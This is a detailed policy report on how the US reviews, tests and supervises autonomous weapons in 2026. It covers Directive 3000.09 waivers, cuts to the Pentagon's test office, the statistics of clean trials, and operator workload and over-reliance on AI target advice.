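Adding trucks to the imaginary munition's target list would clearly require a new review, as would using it in snow after the officials had approved it for deserts. It is less clear whether retraining its image recognition to find tanks better in sandstorms would require one, because the algorithm would change but the targets and the place would not. The Army would have to test the new software either way, because the directive requires tests to make sure that changes have not weakened critical safety features. The results might help settle the question, since if the munition now makes different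 mistakes, the evidence the officials used to approve it is out of date.

Before fielding, a service must also show that it can reprogram the weapon quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour. Fast reprogramming is valuable when thousands of copies share a fault, but it also allows the software to change much faster than three senior officials can review it. In practice, oversight therefore depends heavily on whoever decides that an update is minor.

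### Waiving the review

Any of the four officials who take part in the two rounds can ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive the senior review "in cases of urgent military need". The directive does not define urgency or limit how long a waiver lasts.

As the directive is worded, a waiver lifts the requirement for senior review but not the separate duties to test the weapon and review its legality. Without the senior review, however, no official at that level has to check that those duties were carried out properly.

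The law reproduced in AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061* requires that Congress be told of each waiver within 30 days, including how long it is expected to last. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, point out that the law does not require an update if a waiver runs past that date. They suggest requiring one, along with regular updates on waivers that have no end date. This seems a modest and sensible change, since an urgent need may justify fielding a weapon before the paperwork is finished but cannot easily explain a delay of two years in finishing it.

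### The order to update the directive

The White House's *Artificial Intelligence in the National Security Enterprise* (2026) gives the text of NSPM-11, President Trump's June 2026 memorandum on AI across the armed forces and intelligence agencies. The memorandum ordered the update to Directive 3000.09, due by 3 September, and requires the Pentagon to review the directive every year. The stated reasons were to keep up with AI's changing capabilities and to ensure that the armed forces adopt AI deliberately and in a way that respects the chain of command.

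No updated directive, official announcement or news report of one had come to light by early December 2026, so nobody outside the government can say what, if anything, has changed. The Pentagon may still have met its deadline. The law requires it to notify the defence committees in Congress of changes within 30 days, but the public may not see that notice. The memorandum also called for a classified annex on sensitive matters, so some new rules could be secret.

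The order could lead to stricter or looser rules. It does not mention the senior review, the waiver or "appropriate levels of human judgment". It calls for "eliminating unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", and officials in a hurry might well count the senior review as one. But it also requires rigorous testing and military AI that is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and these requirements are good reasons to keep the review.

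Much may depend on the word "controllable". The memorandum defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and its outcomes "and take corrective action as needed". A system might meet that definition even if its operator recalled the other nine munitions only after watching one hit a tractor. The 2023 directive also calls for people to exercise judgement over the use of force, which better protects the person on the tractor.

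Gallego doubted that the Pentagon could properly analyse the risks to American troops in 90 days, and warned that an adversary might manipulate hastily fielded weapons into causing an incident. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, the House Armed Services Committee's draft of the 2027 defence bill would extend the policy to AI that helps plan operations or recommends targets. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, called this a "big change". It would cover much of the software that the current directive leaves out.

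The House draft would give the Pentagon a year to finish the work. The Senate committee's draft goes further and would write the existing review process into law, the Arms Control Association reported. This would make it much harder for a defence secretary to abolish the review. Basumallik and colleagues note that the Senate draft does not directly address the waiver, so it is unclear whether the waiver would survive.

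### New buyers for uncrewed weapons

While the rules are under revision, the Pentagon is reorganising the way it buys and uses these weapons. According to CSIS, it set up the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group in late 2025 with a budget of $225 million, then requested roughly $54 billion for the group for fiscal year 2027. In July 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the creation of a single manager for the department's offensive and defensive uncrewed systems (Williams, 2026, *Under new management*). In September he announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, which *Hegseth plans 'Autonomous Warfare Command'* (Peniston, 2026) describes as the military's 12th combatant command. A combatant command runs operations in a region or of a particular kind, using forces that the Army, Navy and other services have trained and equipped.

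Hegseth wants the new command to have "service-like authorities", which would let it do some of the work of a service as well as use weapons. Vincent obtained a memo of 30 November that sets 1 October 2027 as the command's start date. The officials setting it up report directly to Hegseth and planned to talk to Congress by the end of December 2026 about its powers to buy weapons. They wrote that the secretary can delegate the powers he already has if Congress does not act.

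The 2023 directive only partly separates the organisation that wants a weapon from the officials who review it. The services submit weapons, and officials outside the services approve them. But one of the three officials who must sign before fielding is the under secretary who oversees buying, and all the civilian signatories work for the defence secretary, who is pressing for faster adoption.

It is unclear whether the new Autonomous Warfare Command would have to submit weapons for review. The directive gives that duty to the services, the Pentagon's agencies and Special Operations Command, and mentions other combatant commands only as users. If the new command starts developing or buying its own weapons, the updated directive should give it the same duty. Otherwise the command might argue that the duty belongs to someone else.

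The Senate's draft defence bill would make the head of a new robotics command the main authority for operational tests of robotic and autonomous systems, according to PolicyRisk, which summarises bills. The same commander could buy limited amounts of test and prototype equipment, with each contract capped at $20 million. The cap is small by Pentagon standards, and there are good reasons to let the people who will fight with a weapon help to test it. But a commander who has chosen a prototype and promised results has an interest in seeing it pass. The senior officials would be relying on that commander's tests, so their own independence would not fully solve the problem.

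The pressure for speed also affects weapons that are likely to be exempt from senior review. *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) reported in November on a memo intended to reform the lengthy approval processes for counter-drone weapons. Many of these weapons would defend bases or vehicles under an operator's supervision and would not need senior review, which leaves the ordinary approval process as the main check before fielding. Troops without defences against drones are in real danger, so the case for speed is strong, but a gun that fires automatically at small objects in the air must also be able to recognise a friendly helicopter.

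### Legal review under Article 36

Before adopting a weapon, a state should check that international law allows its use. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires the more than 170 states that have joined it to determine whether using a new weapon would be unlawful "in some or all circumstances". The United States has not joined, but it has reviewed the legality of new weapons under its own policy since the 1970s. Directive 3000.09 requires legal reviews for both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, including when a military service modifies them.

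The ICRC published a guide to these reviews in 2006. Put simply, a reviewer should consider the following questions:

- Does a treaty or a customary rule specifically ban the weapon, as one does for lasers designed to blind people?
- Does it cause injuries or suffering beyond what its military purpose requires?
- Can its users aim it at a particular military target and limit its effects, or does it strike soldiers and civilians alike?
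- Would it cause widespread, long-term and severe damage to the natural environment?
- If no existing rule covers it, is it compatible with the principles of humanity and the dictates of public conscience?

States disagree about whether the last question is a legal test in its own right. The question about aiming is usually the hardest for autonomous weapons. A lawyer can review a rifle without knowing whom a soldier will shoot, because the soldier makes that choice later and must obey the law then. The imaginary munition makes part of the choice itself, so the lawyer reviewing it needs to know what it recognises as a tank, how often it is wrong and what else is likely to be in the box. The same software might be lawful to use in an empty desert but not in a farming district in winter. A useful legal review would therefore state where and how the armed force may use the weapon, and support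 those limits with test results.

Software updates make it less clear what counts as a new weapon. The ICRC's guide also covers existing weapons that a state modifies in a way that changes their function. A practical approach is to look at what an update does:

| Update to the munition | New legal review? |
|---|---|
| Corrects the battery display | No, as long as tests show that nothing else has changed |
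| Retrains the image recognition to find the same tanks | A lawyer should see the new error rates and decide |
| Adds trucks to the target list | Yes |
| Adds hunt mode to a munition that had only confirm mode | Yes |
| Lets the munition keep learning after fielding | Yes, and again whenever its behaviour moves outside the limits already reviewed |

These answers are an interpretation of the rules, not an agreed international standard. A weapon that keeps learning is particularly difficult to review because there may be no single update to examine. The Congressional Research Service reads Directive 3000.09 as requiring new tests when machine learning changes a weapon's operating state. Lawyers would then at least have test results to review.

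Article 36 has two large weaknesses as a safeguard that outsiders can rely on. First, few states are known to carry out the reviews regularly. Estimates have usually been around twenty, though some others may do so without announcing it. Second, the treaty does not require a state to publish its results, or even to reveal that it has reviewed a particular weapon. A state can therefore get no public credit for rejecting a bad design on its lawyers' advice, and other governments may never find out if it skips the review altogether.

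### Britain, China, Russia and Israel

Britain has joined the Protocol, and military lawyers review its new weapons. In November 2024 the Ministry of Defence also published *JSP 936*, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, a rulebook that covers AI across defence, not just in weapons. It requires defence organisations to appoint senior officers responsible for AI and to assess ethical risks throughout a system's life. Riskier projects need approval from more senior people.

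The British and American rules have different gaps because they define their scope differently. Directive 3000.09 covers weapons based on what they can do without an operator, even if they don't use AI, while *JSP 936* covers systems that use AI, including those that aren't weapons. AI software that recommends targets to a commander is within the British rules but outside the American directive. A simple automatic weapon without AI could be outside *JSP 936*, though British lawyers would still have to review it. The American directive is more specific about which officials must sign before an autonomous weapon goes into service.

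Much less is public about the other three countries, and most of it comes from their statements at international meetings. China has joined the Protocol but has not published a procedure comparable to Directive 3000.09. In a 2018 paper for the CCW talks, it defined the weapons of concern narrowly, as those that have no human involvement at any stage, cannot be stopped once started and can learn beyond what people expected. The imaginary munition would not fit that description if its operator could call it back.

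Russia has also joined the Protocol. It has said at the CCW talks that existing law is sufficient and that Article 36 does not oblige states to share the results of their reviews. Israel has not joined, but its officials have said that it reviews new weapons for legality. These statements do not show whether military lawyers have ever stopped or changed an autonomous weapon, which would be much more informative.

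### Is the American review strict enough?

Human Rights Watch called the 2023 directive "an inadequate response" to the ethical, legal and security risks of autonomous weapons. Klare (2023) thought it seemed designed to make fielding them easier. Both descriptions fit the text, because the directive does not prohibit any particular weapon. A service that can satisfy three officials, or get a waiver, can field an autonomous weapon that chooses human targets.

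The critics, including Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, also object that the directive applies only to the Defense Department and not to the CIA. Even within the department, the exemptions cover defensive weapons and anything a service intends to use only semi-autonomously.

Secrecy makes all this harder to judge. When the Congressional Research Service updated its summary in March 2026, senior officials had not publicly confirmed whether the United States was developing lethal autonomous weapons. Official descriptions of the policy can also be wrong. In June 2026, a Pentagon official told NOTUS that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop" (*The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*). The directive does not require a human in the loop, as *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Horowitz, 2025) had already pointed out.

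Supporters reply that a clear process makes responsible fielding more likely. Advocates and experts told Breaking Defense that the flowchart and the working group made the policy easier to use without adding major new restrictions. This defence is reasonable because developers who do not understand a review may avoid autonomy that would have made a weapon safer, or look for ways around the rules. The process also requires a service to explain its weapon to people who did not design it and are not competing for the same budget.

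Horowitz, who led the 2023 revision, told NOTUS that he was not especially worried about the new update, because he trusted the military to want reliable weapons. Soldiers have good reasons to want them, but the Army wanted a reliable Patriot and still sent it to war with faults that its own tests had revealed. In his AI strategy of January 2026, Hegseth also asked the department to accept more risk for the sake of speed. Basumallik and colleagues quote its statement that the dangers of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", meaning AI that does not do quite what its users want.

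Both sides would have more evidence if the Pentagon published how many weapons it sent for senior review each year, how many the officials rejected or sent back, and how many received waivers. It could do this without naming any weapon. A review that had sent back five weapons out of twenty would be much easier to defend than one that had approved all twenty, although it would also help to know whether the services had withdrawn their worst proposals before review.

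## Testing a weapon and knowing what the tests prove

The officials who approve an autonomous weapon rely heavily on test results, and the service that wants the weapon runs most of the tests. One failed trial is enough to prove that a weapon can fail, but showing that it seldom fails takes far more trials than most people expect. AI makes this harder.

The hardest part to test is the learned component, which is software that engineers trained instead of writing line by line. To make the imaginary munition from the previous section recognise tanks, its developers would train a neural network on many thousands of labelled pictures, adjusting millions of numbers until the network's outputs mostly matched the labels. No line of the finished software describes a tank. An engineer can read the code that keeps the munition inside its box on the map, but the only dependable way to learn how the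 network classifies a tractor under snow is to test it on pictures of snow-covered tractors.

### Five stages of testing

The U.S. Department of Defense requires software checks and realistic trials, in which testers must also look for "unanticipated emergent behavior", meaning things a weapon does that nobody designed it to do. A thorough programme for the munition would go in this order:

1. Engineers check the software against its specification. They confirm that the munition stays in its box, obeys a recall order and disarms itself after 40 minutes. They can test rules like these very thoroughly and sometimes prove them mathematically. They cannot do this for "recognise a tank", because nobody can write down what every tank looks like from every angle. Nor can this stage show that the specification asked for the right things.
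2. The software flies simulated missions, thousands of them in a night, including some that would be too dangerous to stage, such as a crowd running across a road. Simulation is good at finding situations that confuse the network. But a simulated snowfield contains only what its programmers put there, and the network may react to something they left out, such as glare.
3. Real munitions fly on a test range. Engineers measure how often the camera and network recognise a tank at a given distance, in a given light. Ranges are tidy places, though, and the network may see the same few old vehicles in every trial.
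4. Ordinary soldiers use the munition in a mock battle against a unit that jams it, hides from it and sets out decoys. This is the first stage to test the crew along with the machine, so it could expose operators who approve every picture without looking. The opposing unit is only as inventive as its members, and a real enemy will have longer to think.
5. The service monitors the munition after fielding it. Only this stage includes real enemies and real civilians. It finds faults after they may already have killed someone, and it misses any attack that nobody recorded.

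### The drone-boat trials of 2025

The US Navy ran into several of these problems while testing small uncrewed boats off California in 2025. In May, more than a dozen boats running Anduril's software rejected their instructions and stopped, the Wall Street Journal reported that November. Stopping was the fail-safe, so in that sense the software worked, but other vessels could have hit the idle boats, and sailors had to tow them in.

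Reuters obtained video of a separate trial in July. One boat stalled, and while officials tried to fix the software, a second boat hit its side, flew over its deck and landed back in the water. Rival companies Saronic and BlackSea Technologies had built the boats. A few weeks earlier, a BlackSea boat had suddenly accelerated and capsized the support boat towing it, throwing the captain into the sea. Reuters attributed the accidents to software failures and human error, including breakdowns in communication between the boats' own systems and autonomy software from outside suppliers. The Pentagon then paused a contract worth nearly $20 million with one of those suppliers, L3Harris.

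Checking each company's software separately could easily have missed faults in how the products worked together. Nobody died, and the Navy learned about the problems before it had to depend on the boats in a war, which is a good reason to hold trials. The accidents alone do not show how often such boats fail, because that also depends on how many runs went well.

### What a clean record proves

If the munition never attacks the wrong thing in 3,000 trials, its failure rate could be zero, but it could also be higher and the munition got lucky. After *n* independent trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/*n*. So 3,000 clean trials support a claim, with 95% confidence, that the munition fails less than about once in 1,000 trials.

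The rule comes from finding the failure rate at which a weapon would still have a 5% chance of passing every trial. If it fails each trial with probability *p*, it passes all *n* with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for *p* gives roughly 3/*n*. For example, a munition that fails once in 1,000 trials on average has about a 5% chance of passing 3,000 in a row, since 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ is about 0.05.

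| Clean trials | Highest failure rate still plausible | Failures in 10,000 uses at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | about 1 in 10 | about 1,000 |
| 300 | about 1 in 100 | about 100 |
| 3,000 | about 1 in 1,000 | about 10 |
| 30,000 | about 1 in 10,000 | about 1 |

The middle column gives upper limits, and the true rate may be much lower. But an official who approves the munition after 3,000 trials without a failure should be prepared for about ten wrongful attacks in 10,000 uses. If the munition fails once in testing, it needs about 4,700 trials instead of 3,000 to support the same claim.

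If a munition costs $50,000 (an invented price) and each trial destroys one, 3,000 trials cost $150 million. Testers can save most of that by flying munitions without warheads and recording what each one would have attacked.

Testers also have to count the munition's encounters with things it should leave alone, rather than just its flights. Even 3,000 flights over empty desert don't show whether it would attack a tractor, because it never encounters one. Tractors, ambulances and surrendering crews each need their own count, because a network that handles one well may handle another badly.

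### Why 3,000 trials may be worth only 30

The 3/*n* rule assumes that trials are independent, meaning that the result of one doesn't help predict the next, but trials on a range seldom are. Suppose testers set up 30 scenes and fly the munition over each one 100 times. If it reacts to a scene in the same way every time, the 100 flights over that scene amount to one trial. The testers then have 30 independent trials, not 3,000, and can rule out only failure rates above about 1 in 10. In practice, wind, light and viewing angle vary a little between flights, so the effective number of independent trials is somewhere between 30 and 3,000. A test report should therefore give the number of different scenes as well as the number of flights.

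The rule also assumes that the weapon will meet the same conditions in use as in testing. Suppose the munition makes no mistakes in the desert but attacks one in 20 snow-covered tractors. It would have a perfect record in 3,000 desert trials. If it then encounters 10,000 tractors in wartime, a fifth of them covered in snow, it will attack about 100, ten times the upper limit estimated from the desert trials.

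An enemy makes this worse by looking for conditions in which the weapon fails and then creating them. Daniel Patt of the Hudson Institute told Congress in 2024 that Excalibur, an American GPS-guided artillery shell, was about 70% effective when Ukraine first used it and about 6% effective six weeks later, after Russia had adapted its jamming. The old test results were still accurate for the conditions tested, but they no longer showed how well the shell would work in Ukraine.

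### When an update makes old results obsolete

Retraining a network can change any of the numbers inside it, so a version that has learned to ignore tractors in snow may have become worse at telling tanks from trucks in a sandstorm. The 3,000 clean trials tested the earlier version. The engineers need to check whether the new version behaves the same way, even though they may have good reasons to think it does.

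The easiest check is to run the new version on recordings from earlier trials, which catches many new faults in a few hours. The check becomes less informative each time, because developers who know the recordings will tune the software until it passes. Testers should therefore withhold some recordings from the developers.

Testing more versions of a weapon also makes it more likely that one will pass by luck. If a company submits 20 versions that each fail once in 1,000 trials on average, about one of them will probably get through 3,000 trials without failing. The official approving a weapon needs to know how many earlier versions failed the test.

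When software changes, Directive 3000.09 requires testers to recheck the weapon's safety features and identify any new "operating state", such as a new mode. Each new state needs its own tests, and a change to how the weapon moves between states may mean repeating operational trials of the whole system. This precaution is sensible because the Patriot that shot down the Navy jet fired when a routine order moved a launcher from standby to ready. But the directive relies on the Pentagon's test director, whose office has lost most of its staff, to order much of this extra testing.

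### The Pentagon's independent test office

The Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) reports to the defence secretary and Congress, not to the services whose weapons it assesses. Congress created the office in 1983 after scandals over weapons that had failed in war or in trials, including the M16 rifle in Vietnam (letter from Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross, Senator Warren's office, 2026). Congress added live-fire testing, which examines what happens when weapons hit vehicles, after Army officials allegedly misled lawmakers about the Bradley armoured vehicle (Terrill, 2026, *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns*).

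The office oversees standards for testing autonomous weapons in realistic trials and for collecting data on them after they are fielded. It approves the operational test plans of major programmes and any others it chooses to oversee, and judges whether the weapons it oversees have met the standards.

On 27 May 2025, Hegseth ordered the Pentagon's testing office to shrink to 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader, according to Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025). The order also ended the office's contractor support. Hegseth wrote in the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025) that a review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that slowed the delivery of weapons to troops. He expected to save $300 million a year.

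The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, examined the results. The staffing and oversight figures below come from its report, *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), and from Military Times' coverage of the audit, *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). The budget figures come from *RDT&E Programs (R-1)* (2026), published by the Department of War (the Pentagon's secondary name).

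| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Authorised civilian posts | 126 in May 2025 | 30 in June 2025, 45 in January 2026 |
| Programmes under oversight | 265 in fiscal 2024 | 173 in fiscal 2025 |
| Total budget | $336.1 million for 2026 | $112.4 million requested for 2027 |
| Live-fire testing | $108.1 million for 2026 | $11.0 million requested for 2027 |

Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) noted that about 106 of the original 126 posts were filled. The partial recovery since the cuts has mostly been in space and cyber. The land warfare team went from 19 posts to four and had regained one by January.

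The 2027 request would cut the budget by two-thirds. It includes nothing for a line that received $76.5 million in 2026. That line pays for modernising test methods across the department, among other things, according to HigherGov's *Operational Test Activities and Analyses*. The saving is odd because the department is buying AI that the old methods are poorly suited to test. Congress had not passed the 2027 defence bills when the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 Defense Budget* (2026) appeared in early September, so the cut was still a proposal. Meanwhile, the Senate's draft defence bill would give the office new duties on autonomous weapons, the Arms Control Association reported.

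### What the cuts have changed

The remaining staff told GAO that they had taken on more programmes, some in fields they did not know well. They lost access to a contractor's store of test data for about two months. They also reported a gap in expertise on electronic warfare, which includes the jamming that can stop an operator from calling off an attack.

According to Military Times, the office used to have deputy directors with roughly the standing of a two-star general, and the reorganisation gave their work to more junior staff. It is harder for someone several grades below a general to say that the general's favourite weapon is not ready.

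Much of the concern is about weapons that the office doesn't oversee. In February 2026 it oversaw only 15 of roughly 110 projects in the Pentagon's "middle tier", a fast route for buying new weapons. Staff worried that the services might use this route to avoid operational and live-fire tests. Directive 3000.09 does not allow that for autonomous weapons, because its testing rules apply however the Pentagon buys a weapon and whether or not the office oversees it. But without the office's oversight, the service that wants the weapon also judges whether its tests were good enough.

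Members of Congress objected from the start. Senator Jack Reed called the cuts "reckless and damaging". *House appropriators question cuts to independent weapons testers* (Bertuca, 2025) reported that in June 2025 the House Appropriations Committee asked Hegseth to explain why the cuts were being made when the need for independent testing was growing. Congress later required the department to request enough money for the office to do its legal duties, and asked for a report on the effects of the reorganisation. The report had not arrived by May 2026. Outside government, the Stimson Center's *Gutting Military Testing Office May Be the Deadliest Move Yet* argued that the cost of fielding faulty weapons would far exceed the savings.

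The critics have not shown that the cuts have harmed anyone. GAO identified a risk but did not report that a faulty weapon had reached troops, and it acknowledged that the changes had streamlined some processes. Some programmes also left the oversight list for ordinary reasons, such as cancellation or the end of their tests. Still, a shortage of testers makes faults less likely to be found, so the lack of a known case is weak evidence that the cuts are safe. Warren and Norcross wrote that the department had supplied no analysis to justify the cuts, and its argument would be stronger if it published the review on which Hegseth based his order.

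Outsiders have also lost a source of information, because by 31 July 2026 the office had removed all its unclassified annual reports from its website. According to POGO, a watchdog group that has put copies online, the Pentagon called this a "proactive measure" for operational security. The reports had been public for years, so removing them does little to keep their contents from a foreign intelligence service. Outsiders would lose more if the office stopped publishing new reports.

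### Learning in combat or testing first

In November 2025, Hegseth defended the general approach, saying, "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." He meant that the department would accept more faults in new weapons so that troops would not have to fight without those weapons.

Ukraine is the best argument for this. Its drone makers get reports from the front and can change radios and software within weeks as Russian jamming changes. A two-year test programme would deliver a drone designed for jammers that Russia no longer used. In a country under invasion, people also die because weapons arrive late. Combat also reveals faults that trials miss. The Wall Street Journal reported that Ukraine's security service stopped using Anduril's Altius drones in 2024 after some crashed or missed their targets. Anduril replied that such problems are typical of weapons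 development.

The Pentagon is trying to copy some of this. Its comptroller, Jules Hurst, said the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group was working with companies "live right now", testing their autonomy tools and giving them immediate feedback, ExecutiveGov reported.

But combat gives much better feedback about some mistakes than others. When a drone misses a tank, the drone's crew notices and complains to the manufacturer. When a drone that has cut its radio link kills a farmer, there may be no video, and the crew may record a successful strike. Manufacturers who rely only on combat feedback will therefore tend to produce weapons that hit more often, but not necessarily ones that are better at avoiding the wrong people. Testing weapons in combat also puts civilians at risk without their consent.

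Ukraine's experience is mostly with drones whose pilots choose the targets, so it offers less support for quickly fielding weapons that choose their own. The United States also has more time to test than a country fighting off an invasion.

Testing does not have to be slow. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025) found that leading companies bring complex products to market quickly by testing them repeatedly during development, and it made 13 recommendations for the Pentagon to do more of this. According to Senator Warren's office, the department had acted on none of them by August 2026. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) notes that President Trump's June memorandum called for standard ways of testing high-security AI within 120 days. Common methods would help if enough qualified people remain to apply them.

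A reasonable compromise would be to field weapons quickly while people choose the targets, and to demand much stronger evidence before letting software choose. The munition could go to troops with only its confirm mode enabled. Its hunt software would run in the background, recording what it would have attacked without being able to attack anything. If 100 munitions each encountered two vehicles a day, the Army would have records of 3,000 encounters in 15 days, in real weather and against a real enemy.

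Some of those encounters would be near-repeats, so the total would count for fewer than 3,000 independent trials. Operators also mistake tractors for tanks, so their choices would be an imperfect standard for judging the software. People outside the unit would need to review a sample of the recordings, including cases where the operator and the software agreed, since both may have been wrong.

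## Supervising a weapon in use

If the Army fields the imaginary munition with only its confirm mode enabled, an operator sees a picture of each target and approves or rejects the attack. This protects a farmer on a snow-covered tractor only if the operator can recognise the tractor, has time to look and is free to reject the attack. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado also approved the shot, but had little chance to question it.

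### What a supervisor needs

To do more than press a button, a supervisor needs five things:

- knowledge of the weapon and of the area where it is operating;
- enough time to examine each target, and to look again if the picture is unclear;
- a working link that carries pictures back and orders out;
- authority to refuse an attack;
- a way to stop the attack that takes effect before impact.

A gap in one of these can make the others ineffective. If a recall order takes ten seconds to work, an expert who spots the tractor five seconds before impact cannot stop the strike.

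The ICRC argues that users must understand what a weapon's sensors measure, what target profile triggers an attack, and how darkness, weather or enemy deception could affect the result. Users of GPS-guided bombs already need similar knowledge, because an enemy can broadcast false GPS signals.

Knowledge of the area goes out of date much faster. In 2026 a missile hit a school in Iran and killed 175 people, most of them young girls. *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) reports that the technology scholar Kevin Baker blamed old information in the Maven Smart System. The school had stopped being part of a Revolutionary Guard compound by 2016. If Baker is right, an officer who carefully checked the target against the same database would still have approved it. A useful check needs a source that the software did not use,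 such as a recent photograph.

Operators may have the authority to refuse an attack but not use it in practice. An operator who refuses to attack a real tank may see it kill friendly soldiers an hour later, but one who approves an attack on a tractor may never learn of the mistake. This makes approval the easier choice. Commanders who want honest refusals have to accept that some will be wrong.

### Limits before launch and intervention afterwards

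A commander can limit a weapon's targets, area, flying time and number of attacks before activating it, and a supervisor can intervene while it is operating. The limits still work when the radio fails, but they cannot adapt to something unexpected, such as a school bus. A supervisor can intervene to protect the bus only if somebody sees it in time.

The ICRC wants a treaty that requires both. Users cannot know exactly what an autonomous weapon will strike, so when they activate it, they must be satisfied that any strike it could make would be lawful, across the whole area and for the whole time it is active. Nobody can make that judgement about a weapon that roams widely for hours.

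| | ICRC proposal | The munition in hunt mode |
|---|---|---|
| Targets | Only objects that are military by nature, and never people | Tanks, but not ordinary trucks that soldiers have borrowed |
| Area and duration | Limits on both | A small box and a short flight |
| Number of attacks | A limit on engagements | One per munition, and a cap on how many fly at once |
| Surroundings | No civilians or civilian objects present | Empty desert, not farmland |
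| Intervention | As far as feasible, a person can supervise, step in promptly and switch the weapon off | Live video and a recall order that works |
| If that is not feasible | The weapon destroys or disarms itself | It disarms itself after a set time |

The right-hand column is an interpretation, since the ICRC does not propose numbers.

The rule on targets depends on how stable their status is. A tank is a military target almost anywhere, but a hotel is one only in certain circumstances, such as when troops are staying there. A truck that carries soldiers in the morning may carry civilians in the afternoon. People's status can change within seconds, and a sensor may have trouble distinguishing a soldier putting down a rifle to surrender from one about to raise it. The ICRC would therefore ban autonomous weapons that target people directly. The ban would not cover a munition that attacks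 a tank, even though it will usually kill the crew, because the tank triggers the attack.

The limits on area, duration and surroundings depend on one another. Suppose scouts find no civilian vehicles in the box or within 5 km of it. A car just outside that area, travelling at 60 km/h, covers a kilometre a minute and could enter the box five minutes later. To rule this out for the munition's full 40-minute flight, the scouts would have to clear a belt 40 km wide around the box. A commander who cannot do that can shorten the flight.

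According to the ICRC, most autonomous weapons in use today already come close to meeting these limits. Armed forces typically use them against missiles, radars and warships, mostly where there are no civilians, and a human supervises almost all of them. States agreed as early as 1907 that certain naval mines must become harmless once their users lose control of them.

The limits would still have a real military drawback. They would rule out using autonomous weapons to hunt for infantry, supply trucks or anything else in a town where people still live, and such attacks are much of what drones do in a modern war. A force could still attack those targets with weapons whose operators choose each one. The ICRC thinks existing law may already require using such a weapon when one is available and would reduce the harm to civilians.

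### One operator, twenty drones

Suppose one operator supervises 20 drones, and each sends six requests an hour for permission to attack. If the operator spends 30 seconds on each of the 120 requests, the checks take the whole hour, leaving no time to take a break, answer the radio or look at a request again.

The operator will also fall behind because requests arrive irregularly. Sometimes the operator is idle for a minute and then gets four requests at once. There is no spare time later in the hour to make up the lost minute, so the queue keeps growing.

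| Time per check | Share of the hour spent checking | Average wait before a check begins |
|---|---|---|
| 15 seconds | 50% | about 8 seconds |
| 20 seconds | 67% | 20 seconds |
| 24 seconds | 80% | 48 seconds |
| 27 seconds | 90% | about 2 minutes |
| 30 seconds | 100% | keeps growing |

The waits come from a standard queueing formula, *us*/[2(1 − *u*)], where *s* is the time per check and *u* is the share of the hour spent checking. It assumes that requests arrive at random and that every check takes the same time. As *u* approaches 1, the bottom of the fraction approaches zero and the wait rises steeply.

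If each check takes 15 seconds, the operator is free for half the hour, but the checks are less thorough. Fifteen seconds may be enough to recognise a tank on an open road, but not to notice that its crew is climbing out with their hands up. The commander could instead keep the 30-second checks and give the operator ten drones. This would also leave the operator free for half the hour, and the average wait would be 15 seconds.

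Waits can also be much longer than the average. If all 20 drones find the same convoy at once, the last request waits nine and a half minutes for a 30-second check to begin. During that delay, a drone that needs approval to fire can lose its target, while one that attacks unless somebody objects can attack before anyone has checked the request.

Armed forces are adopting AI partly to do more targeting with fewer people. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) describes how a US Army corps used Maven with 20 people to match the performance of a targeting cell of more than 2,000 people from the 2003 Iraq war. If both handled the same number of targets, each person in the newer team was responsible for about a hundred times as many. Whether that is harmful depends on whether the extra people in the 2003 cell were catching one another's mistakes or mostly copying coordinates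 between computers.

### Do people notice when the AI is wrong?

In 2022 Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested how readily people accept military advice from AI. They surveyed 9,000 adults in the United States, Britain, France, Sweden, Australia, Japan, South Korea, China and Russia. Participants used the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail to judge whether it belonged to their own side or the enemy. After five practice rounds they did ten more, with seven or ten seconds for each and parts of the aircraft hidden.

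In most rounds, participants gave an answer and then received a suggestion, which they could accept or ignore. The suggestion came from an AI or a human analyst, described as either extensively tested or still in testing, and was right or wrong at random. Over-reliance on AI followed a pattern like the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their understanding of it. Few participants knew much about AI, and only 25 of the 9,000 answered both of the study's factual questions about it correctly.

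The study is now mainly of historical interest, because it tested the general public and predates the wide use of chatbots. In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier study who were 25 or younger and had attended university. Except for the practice scores, these results come from the easier rounds with AI advice, where participants could see enough to work out the answer.

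| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Followed wrong advice, as a share of all rounds | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Followed wrong advice, as a share of rounds with wrong advice (adjusted) | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Recorded as rejecting correct advice, as a share of all rounds | 44.4% | 45.1% |
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |

The second row is the most useful for judging a supervisor, because it shows what happens when the software is wrong. Wrong advice swayed the cadets about one time in 12. If a tenth of the 120 hourly requests in the workload example were wrong, an operator who did as well as the cadets would approve about one wrongful attack an hour.

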